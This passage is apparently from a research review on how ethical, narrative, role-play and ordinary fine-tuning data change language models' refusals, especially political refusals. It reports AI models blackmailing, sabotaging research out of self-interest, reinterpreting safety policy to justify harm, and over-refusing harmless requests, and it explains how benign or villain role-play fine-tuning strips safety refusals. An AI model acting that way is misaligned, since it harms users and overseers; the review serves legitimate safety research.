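| Dilemmas, good conduct with more ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their comparison supports this but doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because the best instruction also told the model which values to have. It told the model to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception, keep to established rules, object loudly to rules it finds unjust, and leave the final decision to humans. The answers written without the instruction also contained some ethics. In the one they print, the assistant says it won't sabotage a competitor because that would compromise its integrity.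 So the better dataset had more reasoning and also somewhat different values. The difference in results wasn't just due to dataset size, since the researchers got similar results when they cut the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each and repeated some of the measurements.

Those values could affect how a model answers political questions. A model that has learned to dislike "deviating from established guidelines and regulations" might become warier of writing a poem that mocks a king in a country where such poems are illegal. The Oversight Board found roughly that pattern in commercial models. But a model that has learned to speak up against unjust rules might become less wary. The misalignment rate can't distinguish between these two models, since neither would act against Kyle.

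### Advice to people with dilemmas of their own

The most surprising result came from data in which the assistant faces no dilemma at all. A user describes a situation where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round someone's oversight, and the assistant advises them. These are plain conversations, with none of the autonomous work found in the tests. Three million tokens of them did as well as the 85-million-token set of dilemmas, which is where the researchers' claim of a 28-fold gain in efficiency comes from. (Their introduction puts the resulting rate at zero. The ratios they give later imply about 1%.)

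To make the advice data, the researchers gave a model a summary of the behaviour that worried them, an AI model's willingness to take extreme action in its own interest. They also gave it Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. The model listed relevant principles and devised situations to test each one. Claude Sonnet 4 then drafted a prompt for each situation and revised it to remove unrealistic details, such as users introducing themselves by name. Next, it was told to follow the constitution and drafted an answer. Finally, Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

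That last rewrite accounted for nearly all of the drop in misalignment. Without it, the rate was 19%, barely below the untreated model's 22%. Skipping the prompt revision instead gave a rate of 2%, within the margin of error of the full method.

Advice about ethical dilemmas isn't enough. The unrewritten answers were also ethical advice, from a capable model instructed to follow the constitution, and they had almost no effect. Fine-tuning a model on ordinary moral advice is therefore unlikely to produce the drop to 1%, and any side effects on refusals may not carry over either. The data are also closer to the tests than they look, because the process that produced them started from a description of the fault that the tests detect.

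The researchers print one randomly chosen conversation from this dataset, and it shows why refusals can be hard to count. A security architect for a power grid asks what share of the network an automatic defence should be able to shut off without human approval. The assistant declines to recommend a number and says the decision belongs with the operations teams, the leadership and possibly the regulators. It then gives several paragraphs of useful analysis. Few judges would count such a long and helpful reply as a refusal, even though the user didn't get the threshold they asked for.

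A model that picked up this habit might treat political questions the same way. If it were asked which of two health policies would save more lives, it could discuss the considerations at length and leave the choice to the voters. That may be what Anthropic wants, and it isn't slanted, but researchers counting refusals would count it as a full answer. We can't tell from one conversation how common the habit is in the data.

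The benefit extended beyond the three tests. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, in which one model probes another for many kinds of bad conduct. Training on the dilemmas themselves lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour on the three tests but didn't improve these broader measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, rarely blackmails anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaves much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

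### A different name, and stories about better machines

If the model falls back on a character from fiction, its behaviour should depend on the name it is given. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by replacing the name Claude with randomly chosen names in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse under the other names, though it also misbehaved fairly often as Claude. The researchers infer that safety training had tied good behaviour partly to the character called Claude, and that the model lost some of that behaviour when it played another AI.

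Companies often build products on Claude and give the assistant its own name. If refusals of harmful or political requests are tied to the name in the same way, they could also change when the name does. Asking the same political questions under several names would take little work and would show whether a model's political caution depends on the character or the subject.

The other way to use this idea is to improve the fiction. Anthropic's researchers gave a base model the constitution and a prompt that introduced a story by Claude about a superintelligent AI, and let it write the story. The stories were openly fictional and weren't specifically about blackmail. They used synthetic document fine-tuning to train a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, then trained it on general chats so that it could hold a conversation. This model misbehaved significantly less often than one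 trained only on the chats.

They then trained at a larger scale on invented blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution. Training on more than 300 million tokens of such documents, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A version with more emphasis on stories about good AI reduced it from 65% to 19%.

Another set of about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, portrayed an AI with good "mental health". The AI sets boundaries, deals with self-criticism and stays calm in hard conversations, and the narration describes its thoughts. Many of the stories involve only a difficult user. Adding them to the other documents reduced blackmail and the other bad acts by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Applying that factor to the 19% would probably be a mistake, because the 19% seems to include some of these gains already. The drop from 25%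 to 19% is itself a reduction by a factor of 1.3.

Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know what the stories need to contain. They believe the psychological themes help, but any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work. They report no comparison with stories about kind humans, or with essays that describe the same AI without a plot. We therefore can't credit the effect to the narrative form, because the model might learn the same thing about AIs from a plain report.

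Using these documents to study refusals is also complicated, because the instructions for the model that revised them included a reminder that "it is often worse to refuse to participate" than to engage with an ambiguous situation. If a model trained on the documents refused fewer political questions, the simplest explanation would be that it had repeatedly read that needless refusals are bad. The Catholic experiment kept direct lessons of this kind out of its training data.

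The documents also did not completely merge the model with the character they describe. The model gave somewhat different answers when the researchers asked what Claude believes than when they asked "what do you think". This difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5, so a model can evidently learn what Claude would say about a subject without always giving that answer itself.

### Principles first, examples afterwards

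A set of examples usually fits more than one principle. Someone who prefers cream cheese to Brie may like cheap things, American things, or just cream cheese. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) used this ambiguity to test whether documents a model trains on earlier can determine which principle it learns from its examples. A Model Spec is a document, like Claude's constitution, that describes how a developer wants its model to behave. After pretraining, the model trains first on synthetic documents about the spec and then on example conversations.

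One experiment used two specs that justified the same cheese preferences differently, one by affordability and the other by loyalty to American culture. Two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model were trained on documents about the specs, with a different spec for each copy. Both were then trained with supervised fine-tuning on the same conversations about cheese.

The copies ended up with different values. The affordability model's answers favored cheaper and more accessible options in art, transport and fashion, topics absent from the cheese data. The America model gave more pro-America answers to political questions about economics and culture. Models trained on the documents and then on ordinary chat data instead of the cheese data showed weaker versions of these values. The result held across four training runs with different random seeds.

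Of the experiments in this group, this one comes closest to politics. The documents stated the pro-America values openly, and the conversations about cheese seem to have strengthened a value already in the model's training documents by letting the model act on it in the first person. A developer who fine-tuned an ordinary model on cheese preferences would have no reason to expect its politics to change.

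The summary of the experiment covers the positions the models endorsed, but not whether they refused requests. A model with firmer pro-America views might refuse to write a speech against American trade policy, much as the Catholic model refused to argue for abortion. It might also write the speech as asked, or write a weak one. The two cheese models would be well suited to testing this because they share a base model and every fine-tuning conversation. If one refused the speech more often than the other, the difference would have to come from the documents.

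Li and colleagues also tried the method on dilemmas like those in Anthropic's tests. Their spec for these dilemmas explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Training on documents about the spec, then on conversations that applied it, reduced the average misalignment rate from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone brought the rates close to these levels. An alternative method, which trains on conversations that include the model's written-out reasoning, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%, respectively.

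The advantage may shrink with enough data. When the researchers increased the number of example conversations to as many as 80,000, the two methods performed about equally on Qwen3-32B, with both close to zero. The test was then too easy to distinguish them. With fewer examples on Qwen2.5-32B, adding the documents worked about as well as using 40 times as many conversations without them.

### Bare rules and explained rules

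Developers disagree about whether a spec should consist mainly of rules or mainly of values. Li and colleagues compared three versions of a spec with the same five rules. The shortest only stated the rules. The second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many smaller ones to match the length of the second. The amount of training data was the same for each version.

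Both longer versions, one with added explanations and one with more rules, led to less misbehaviour than the bare rules, so the improvement can't be credited to explanations alone. Explanations had a clearer advantage against what the researchers call policy misuse, in which the model reinterprets its own safety policy to justify a harmful act.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
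|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with many subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

Political refusals sometimes look like a milder form of the same fault, as when DeepSeek used safety language to avoid discussing Liu Xiaobo. A model that had learned why a safety rule exists might be less likely to misapply it this way. This is speculation, and it assumes that DeepSeek misunderstood a safety rule. If the developer trained the model to avoid Liu Xiaobo and to justify the refusal by citing harmlessness, explaining the safety rule better would not prevent the refusal.

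### Compassion for animals, and whether it lasts

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, taught a model concern for animals, a value that developers mostly do not train for. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as policy memos and news articles, that linked concern for animals with good results without telling the reader to care about animals. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions and answers that favoured animals. On 26 test questions about situations such as moving a colony of urban foxes, the document model scored 77% and the question-and-answer model 40%.

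The comparison favors documents because they were much longer. The document model learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the other from 0.19 million, a 27-fold difference. More importantly, the gap in scores shrank as the researchers continued training both models on ordinary questions and answers unrelated to animals. After 2,500 of these, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was no longer significant.

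Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the improvement persisted when they continued training a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning after it had trained on constitutional documents. Those documents ran to hundreds of millions of tokens, so later training had far more to undo. The reinforcement learning also used tasks about avoiding harm, which were consistent with what the model had already learned. They did not report the effect of months of training on coding or on pleasing users. The animal study suggests that the effects of a small amount of training on values can fade quickly, in which case an accidental effect on political refusals might fade as well.

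The animal study is also one of the few to test a behaviour related to refusal. On a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), the animal model scored 2.04 and the untreated model 2.05 (p = 0.95). So the animal training didn't noticeably change how readily the model helped with forbidden requests. However, the researchers tested base models, and the Catholic experiment suggested that new values may lead to refusals mainly when a model has also learned how to refuse.

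Another result suggests the opposite, though less strongly. To avoid mistaking a general political shift for compassion, the researchers trained a control model on documents about urban density, which they considered a left-wing subject like animal welfare. The animal model scored higher overall (55.7% against 44.8%), but the density model gave more practical recommendations (p = 0.005). Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the animal model may avoid engaging with a question when animals could be harmed.

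That would be an example of spillover, in which a value makes the model reluctant to answer even though it wasn't trained to refuse. The evidence is weak. The test scores 13 aspects of each model's answers, and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The usual correction, though crude, is to multiply the p-value by 13, which gives 0.065, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. They also didn't count refusals separately from vague answers.

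### Does it help to tell it as a story?

Stories about good AI differ from essays in both content and form, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of narrative. In an unreviewed experiment on two small base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, researchers tried to vary only the form. They used pairs of short passages about animal welfare that differed in one feature of the writing. In one pair, the first passage described a worker opening a vent, looking inside, spotting a trapped animal and starting to free it. The second stated that the vent was open, an animal was inside and its removal was under way. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 100 passages of one type, then compared the probabilities it gave to two prepared answers to a moral question.

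Both models favoured animals more after training on the narrative versions than after training on the static ones. Explicit moral words such as "cruelty" had the same effect, while hedged wording and concrete sensory detail had the opposite effect. But most of the fine-tuned versions of the Llama model, including those trained on well-meaning passages, favoured animals less than the original model did, so the styles often differed in how much they reduced this preference.

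"Narrative" here also means little more than events in order. The passages are about 140 characters long and contain no AI or developed fictional characters. The models only had to rate two prepared answers, so they could not refuse. Fine-tuning on long stories or on dialogue could have quite different effects.

### What the released Claude models refuse

None of the published results from these experiments includes a rate of political refusals. But Anthropic measures such refusals in the models it releases, and Kutasov and colleagues say it has applied their methods to every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5. This allows a rough comparison of models from before and after Anthropic adopted the methods.

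Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives the earlier figures. Its test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics, mostly from the United States. Each pair makes the same request from opposite sides, such as the case for Republican healthcare policy and the case for Democratic healthcare policy. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%. Among the other companies' models, Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%.

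The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's report on testing released with the model, describes its refusal rate as similar to that of Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 was the first model trained with the new methods. If large amounts of ethical training made models avoid American politics, this test should have shown a large increase in refusals, and it didn't. The test could not easily have shown a decrease, because the rate was already so low.

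The same card reports that Opus 4.5 refused 77.8% of malicious requests in tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, when it had no extra safety instructions, compared with 48.2% for Opus 4.1. It completed 93.1% of the harmless or ambiguous programming requests, compared with 94.4% for Opus 4.1. Harm refusals therefore rose by about 30 percentage points while political refusals stayed about level. This fits the idea that the two can change independently, but it doesn't show what caused either result, because the models differ in much more than their ethical training.

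Anthropic also trains its models on politics directly. Since early 2024 it has used reinforcement learning to reward replies that fit certain character traits, some of them political. One is to discuss political topics as fairly and objectively as possible. Another is to decline to produce rhetoric that people could use for political advertising or propaganda, which trains the model to refuse some political requests. The test of Opus 4.5 also used Anthropic's public system prompt, which encourages the model to engage with divisive subjects. The advice and the stories could therefore have raised or lowered political refusals by several points while these other measures offset the change.

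By the time of Claude Opus 5, in July 2026, Anthropic was running the political test both with and without the system prompt. This removes the system prompt as a source of confusion, but not the political character training. Anthropic measured over-refusal as the share of harmless requests on sensitive subjects that each model declined, in seven languages including Mandarin and Russian. The results show how much a system prompt can matter.

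| Model | No system prompt | With the Claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 0.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |

These rates are very low, so Anthropic's current training doesn't produce models that refuse harmless requests in large numbers. Because the requests come from 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy, which aren't primarily political, the table doesn't measure how often the models refuse political questions. For Opus 5, adding the system prompt multiplied the refusal rate by five, although the model's weights stayed the same.

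The style of the refusals may be changing more than their number. Anthropic found that Opus 5 often discussed why a request was a problem where Opus 4.8 would flatly decline. In its system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic had already reported that the model tended towards "over-elaborate refusals" and was much readier than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing views in political discussions. A model trained on long explanations of ethical choices might well explain its refusals at length, although the system cards don't trace the habit to that training. Long refusals are harder for researchers to count because a reply that doesn't decline until the fourth paragraph can easily be mistaken for an answer.

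Anthropic's political test also provides little evidence about the questions that models refuse most. The warning to the Oversight Board that protest materials might endanger people came from Claude Opus 4, which predates the new methods. Giving Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 the Board's requests about Thailand and China would at least show whether that caution has increased or decreased, but not why.

To find the cause, someone would have to fine-tune copies of one model on the advice data with and without the final rewrite, then ask each copy the same political questions. The two datasets would cover the same subjects and users' problems, but training on only one reduces blackmail. Any difference in political refusals between the copies would come from the rewritten ethical advice. A Chinese open-weight model would be the best choice because it refuses more political questions before fine-tuning.

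## Role-play data and other harmless-looking data that weaken refusals

Anthropic wrote its stories to give a model a good character to imitate. Companies that run role-play chatbots train models on whatever characters their users enjoy, including villains, and such models tend to refuse fewer harmful requests afterwards. Some of this loss would probably have happened with any character, because models also lose refusals after fine-tuning on school maths or everyday questions. Most experiments measure refusals of harmful requests and usually include politics only as a small category in a longer test.

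### Ninety-five characters

In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 95 copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each on one character from RoleBench, a dataset in which figures from films, novels and real life answer questions in their own voices. They then sent each copy the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions. The original model refused 98.46% of them, and the 95 copies refused 74.78% on average, a drop of 23.7 percentage points.

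They looked more closely at ten characters, repeated the training on two other model families, and averaged the refusal rates over AdvBench and two other sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Before | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 83.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 85.7% |

All three model families refused less often after fine-tuning with either method. LoRA reduced refusals less than full fine-tuning did in Llama but more in Gemma, so a developer can't assume that LoRA is safer.

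Refusal rates differed widely between characters. The model that played Freddy Krueger, the murderer in the *A Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused only 23.5% of harmful requests. The model that played Gaston, the vain hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The models that played Stephen Hawking and Queen Catherine, a shrewd but compassionate ruler, refused 88.9% and 94.0%. All these models had the same kind of training, so fine-tuning alone can't explain the 70-point gap between Freddy and Catherine. Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the order of characters with similar rates is uncertain, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

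A model can fail to refuse a question without helping the user. GPT-4o, which judged the replies, was instructed to check only whether a reply explicitly rejected the question. When a user asked what would happen if they gave their mother bleach to drink, one Gaston model laughed and boasted that "no one drinks like Gaston". That answer is terrible, but it gives no assistance. The original model hadn't refused this question either, but had explained the danger and told the user to call the emergency services.

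A model may also look more cautious after role-play training because it understands fewer requests. On a set of jailbreak attacks, Llama's refusals fell from 78.8% to 46.1%, but Gemma's rose from 30.4% to 35.9%. Some of these attacks hide the request in a cipher or in program code, and the researchers suspect that role-play training weakened the models' ability to decode such requests.

### Holding the model to its old answers

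The same paper proposes a remedy, which rests on the idea that some training examples do more damage than others and that the damaging ones differ between characters. To find them, the researchers compare three versions of the untrained model. One has no special instructions (π_ref), one has the character's profile in its system prompt (π_role), and one has the profile plus instructions to disregard moral and legal limits (π_unsafe). For a question x and its training answer y, they calculate two scores:

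s_role = log [π_role(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

s_unsafe = log [π_unsafe(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that a version of the model gives to the answer. If the plain model gives an answer a probability of 0.001, the role-playing version 0.004 and the unsafe version 0.008, then s_role = log 4 ≈ 1.4 and s_unsafe = log 8 ≈ 2.1. The method flags an example as unsafe when s_unsafe is the larger score, as it is here. Both scores divide by the plain model's probability, so s_unsafe is larger whenever the unsafe version gives the answer a higher probability than the role-playing version does.

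The model then trains on all the examples, with a penalty on the flagged ones:

L = L_CE + λ L_KL

L_CE is the usual loss, which falls as the model gets better at reproducing the character's answers. L_KL measures how far the model's predictions on the examples flagged as risky have moved from those of the original model, and λ sets the weight of this term. The model can still learn how Gaston talks, but it has to stay close to its original behaviour on the flagged examples.

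| Model | Full fine-tuning with remedy | Share of loss recovered | LoRA with remedy | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 87.1% | 64% | 93.6% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.0% | 82% | 92.9% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.2% | 56% | 97.0% | 91% |

The remedy hardly affected role-play quality under full fine-tuning and reduced it slightly under LoRA. The scoring, however, contributed less to this success than the paper claims. Llama refused 73.0% of harmful requests without the penalty, 82.9% with the penalty on randomly chosen examples, and 87.1% with the penalty on the same number of examples selected by score. About 70% of the improvement therefore came from keeping the model close to its old behaviour on some of its training data, regardless of which examples were used. This suggests that much of the damage comes from general drift away from the original model, and less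 from a few dangerous lines.

The method flagged about 40% of the data for Freddy Krueger and Gaston, but also 20% for Stephen Hawking. Zhao and colleagues read Hawking's flagged answers and found fewer traces of the character than in the rest, so the flagged answers read more like ordinary ones. Gaston's flagged answers were harsher and more exaggerated than his other lines, which suggests that a villain's character may cause some of the harm.

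### Ordinary data can do it too

Researchers had known since 2023 that harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions and answers. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, which consists of questions about images. They sent the models 330 requests that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that received a 5.

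| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget some of its safety training as it learns new material, or that the new data might make it favour helpfulness over caution. The second explanation resembles 1a3orn's idea that a model learns to comply from data without refusals. Adding 250 examples of refused harmful requests to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples, the rate was about the same, at 22.1%.

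The paper also gives an early example of role-play data weakening refusals. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of harmless conversations in which it played an obedient agent, and its harmfulness rate rose from 0% to as much as 87.3%. Before this fine-tuning, giving the model the same identity in its system prompt had not been enough to make it comply. Training a model to play a character can therefore weaken its refusals even when assigning that character in a prompt does not.

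In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) tested which harmless examples weaken refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on sets of 100 examples from Alpaca and measured how often it gave fully harmful replies to AdvBench requests. Random sets gave an average rate of 13.0%, a set of requests for lists gave 39.4%, and a set of maths questions gave 56.3%. When the only change to the random examples was to rewrite their answers as lists, the rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%.

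The last comparison is the most informative because the questions and the substance of the answers stayed the same, so format alone accounted for the rise of more than 40 points. He et al. suggest that the training makes a reply more likely to open with "1." instead of an apology. This matters if the first few words largely decide whether a model refuses. Ethical or narrative data could have the same effect. If a dataset gives moral advice in numbered steps, or opens every story in the middle of the action, that format could change refusals even if the moral content or plot did not.

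Newer models have the same weakness. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that standard LoRA training on school maths problems substantially reduced the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than training on harmful data did. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism that steers the output towards a refusal, and that this would explain why models lose refusals so easily and why they can recover them.

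### Is a character worse than ordinary data?

Zhao and colleagues can't answer this from their own results because they didn't train a model on the same questions with plain answers. Their results can be roughly compared with those of He and colleagues, who used the same 520 requests and the same size and generation of Llama. After training on 100 random Alpaca examples, He and colleagues' Llama-3-8B gave fully harmful replies to 25.9% of the requests. Zhao and colleagues' 95 character models failed to refuse an average of 25.2% of the requests.

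The two numbers are surprisingly close, although the training settings and measures differed. The measure for the ordinary data was stricter, since it counted a reply only if it gave harmful help, not merely if it lacked a refusal. This suggests that playing an average character does no more damage than training on a small amount of everyday questions and answers, and may do less. The differences between characters are better evidence that role-play matters. Training a model on Hawking probably weakens its refusals about as much as training it on any other data, whereas training it on Freddy Krueger weakens them a lot more.

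Zhao and colleagues trained models to answer in a character's voice, not to write or continue stories, so their study provides limited evidence about fiction. A villain in a narrated story may have a different effect from a villain the model speaks as.

### The same training with a different result

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much such results depend on chance. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Alpaca and on Dolly. They trained each model on each dataset five times, changing only the random seed, which controls random choices such as the order of the training examples. They saved a version after each pass through the data. Including those from a control experiment, they had 150 models to test on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories.

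Both models fulfilled substantially more of the requests after fine-tuning on any of the datasets, but the size of the increase varied with the random seed. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four passes fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests, even though the data and settings were identical.

Some of this variation came from the test, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0.7, the same fine-tuned model got different scores when Fraser and colleagues repeated the test. When asked for something cruel to say about Asian students, a Llama model scolded the user on one attempt and wrote xenophobic abuse on another.

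The results from He and colleagues varied even more. Their average of 13.0% for random Alpaca examples came from five runs with a standard deviation of 8.6 points, and training on all of Alpaca gave a standard deviation of 9.2 points. If someone trains one model on stories and another on neutral text, and each has a standard deviation of 8.6 points across runs, the difference between a single run of each has a standard deviation of 8.6 × √2, or about 12 points. A gap of 20 points could then easily be chance. With five runs of each, the standard error falls to about 5.4 points, and a gap of 13 points would be fairly convincing. Confirming a difference of 5 points would take more than 20 runs of each.

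These figures are only a guide, because political refusals may vary less than harmful answers do. The range that Fraser and colleagues found implies a standard deviation of about 4 points, which would require fewer training runs. Still, few researchers train the same model five times, let alone twenty, and a before-and-after difference of a few points from a single run is weak evidence that fine-tuning had an effect.

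### What a neutral control adds

Repeating a run deals with chance, but it can't separate the effect of the stories from the effect of fine-tuning on anything at all. Suppose a Chinese model refuses 40% of a set of political questions. After training on stories it refuses 25%, which looks like a large effect. But if a second copy, trained on cookery articles of the same length, refuses 27%, then the stories account for only two of the fifteen points:

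(25 − 40) − (27 − 40) = 25 − 27 = −2

The neutral copy is a more useful comparison than the original model because the starting rate cancels out. Comparing with the original can also hide an effect. If a model trained on ethics still refuses 40% of the questions, a researcher might conclude that the training did nothing. But the neutral copy refuses only 27%, so the ethics training would have preserved 13 percentage points of refusals that other data would have removed. The Catholic experiment mostly avoided this problem by starting from a base model.

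Fraser and colleagues ran a strict version of this control. They had the original Llama answer the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The training process was the same, but the answers contained almost nothing new to the model. Harmfulness was much lower than after training on the datasets' original answers. With Dolly, it fell below the starting level after one pass through the data, then rose slightly above it with further training. So the damage comes mostly from unfamiliar content or style in the answers, not from the fine-tuning process.

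A control dataset should therefore match the stories or moral advice in length, layout and who wrote the answers. The source of the answers also matters for preventing over-refusal. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and mixed in harmless requests with helpful answers to keep it from refusing too much. With answers from an outside source, the model refused 15.2% of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 5.2% when it had written the answers itself. They used only one seed, so the exact size of this difference is uncertain.

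For role-play, the natural control is a model trained on the same questions answered out of character. A model trained on a villain's answers should also be compared with one trained on a kind character's answers, with the number of jokes, exclamation marks and short replies matched as closely as possible.

Experiments through a company's own fine-tuning service are harder to control. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's interface, the model became less harmful on average, whereas the open models became more harmful. The researchers think OpenAI adds its own safety measures during or after training. If so, these experiments can't isolate the effect of the data.

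### Characters who are kind

If role-playing a villain weakens a model's refusals, role-playing a decent enough character might strengthen them. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to invent a Chinese person who is honest, kind and polite. They also had a strong model answer questions as this person, including 360 items from two personality tests and 249 from the World Values Survey, which covers social, cultural and political values. They turned the answers into a wider range of scenes and fine-tuned four base models and two instruction-tuned models on the result.

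Pang and colleagues report that this training generally protected better against unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak than standard safety fine-tuning, and that the models refused fewer harmless requests. This fits Zhao's results, in which the decent characters lost the least safety. But the training data also included a small number of jailbreak prompts paired with refusals. As in the Catholic experiment, a small share of refusals may have made a large difference, so Pang and colleagues can't credit their result to the character alone.

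*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) shows how to check for such a leak. The method trains a model on harmless statements about personality while deliberately trying to disrupt it. This made the model safer without any examples about harm. But the instructions at the top of every training example ended with a sentence that allowed the model to decline a statement that conflicted with its values. No other text in the data resembled a refusal. The researchers tested the method without that sentence and concluded that it wasn't responsible for the gain. The same small check would be useful in any study of whether stories or moral advice affect refusals.

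A model playing a kind character might also avoid politics. The description Pang and colleagues used calls for someone who "never offends others", and almost any frank answer about abortion or Taiwan will offend somebody. A model that closely followed this trait could become safer on harmful requests but more evasive on political ones. A test of harm refusals and general over-refusal could easily miss this political evasiveness.

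### The political prompts in these tests

Qi and colleagues come closest to measuring how harmless fine-tuning affects refusals of political requests. Their test included 30 requests about political campaigning, one of its 11 categories. Political campaigning, malware, fraud and economic harm were consistently more vulnerable than the other categories across both models and all the harmless datasets. The researchers suggest that the original safety training may have covered some categories less thoroughly.

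A request for campaign material can break a company's rules without helping anyone do harm, so refusing it falls between a harm refusal and a political refusal. The result suggests that fine-tuning removes refusals on political subjects at least as easily as other refusals. I am not confident that this applies to Chinese models, because their developers may have trained political refusals much more thoroughly than OpenAI and Meta trained refusals of campaign requests in 2023.

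The later studies also had political prompts but didn't score them separately. One of the test sets Zhao and colleagues used has a category for political campaigning. SORRY-Bench has ten requests that ask the model to promote political beliefs. Fraser and colleagues had to drop these requests from part of their work on GPT-4o-mini after OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning.

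López-Ávila and colleagues measured political behaviour in much more detail, but in a model they had trained to refuse. Their strongest version of Qwen3-8B refused 84.8% of manipulative political requests, up from 9.5%, and 74% of the safe but dangerous-sounding prompts, up from 2%. To test how well the model distinguished manipulative requests from harmless ones, they wrote 1,539 pairs of political requests on matching topics, one of each kind. Adding similar pairs to the training data cut refusals of the harmless requests from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the manipulative ones fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%.

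Those pairs would suit an experiment on role-play or stories, because refusals of the harmless requests are political refusals as this report uses the term. But Qwen3-8B would be a poor choice of model, because it refused so few of the manipulative requests before training.

Unlike ordinary data, role-play can also make political refusals hard to count, because a model may decline a question that its character couldn't answer. Pang and colleagues mention an earlier project in which a model playing Beethoven refused to write a Python program because Beethoven wouldn't know how. The same model ought to decline a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 for the same reason, and a count of political refusals would include that answer.

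## Safety training that teaches refusals, with and without reasons

Role-play and everyday data weaken refusals that a developer has already trained into a model. Developers usually train these refusals by adding harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, to the fine-tuning data. The model learns to refuse most harmful requests, but it also refuses some harmless ones, which could include political questions. If the training refusals came with reasons, the model might learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and one recent experiment tests this by training on the reasons and the refusals separately.

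### How far a thousand refusals reach

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B gave safe replies to more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B to about 75%. But the models also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that look toxic, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

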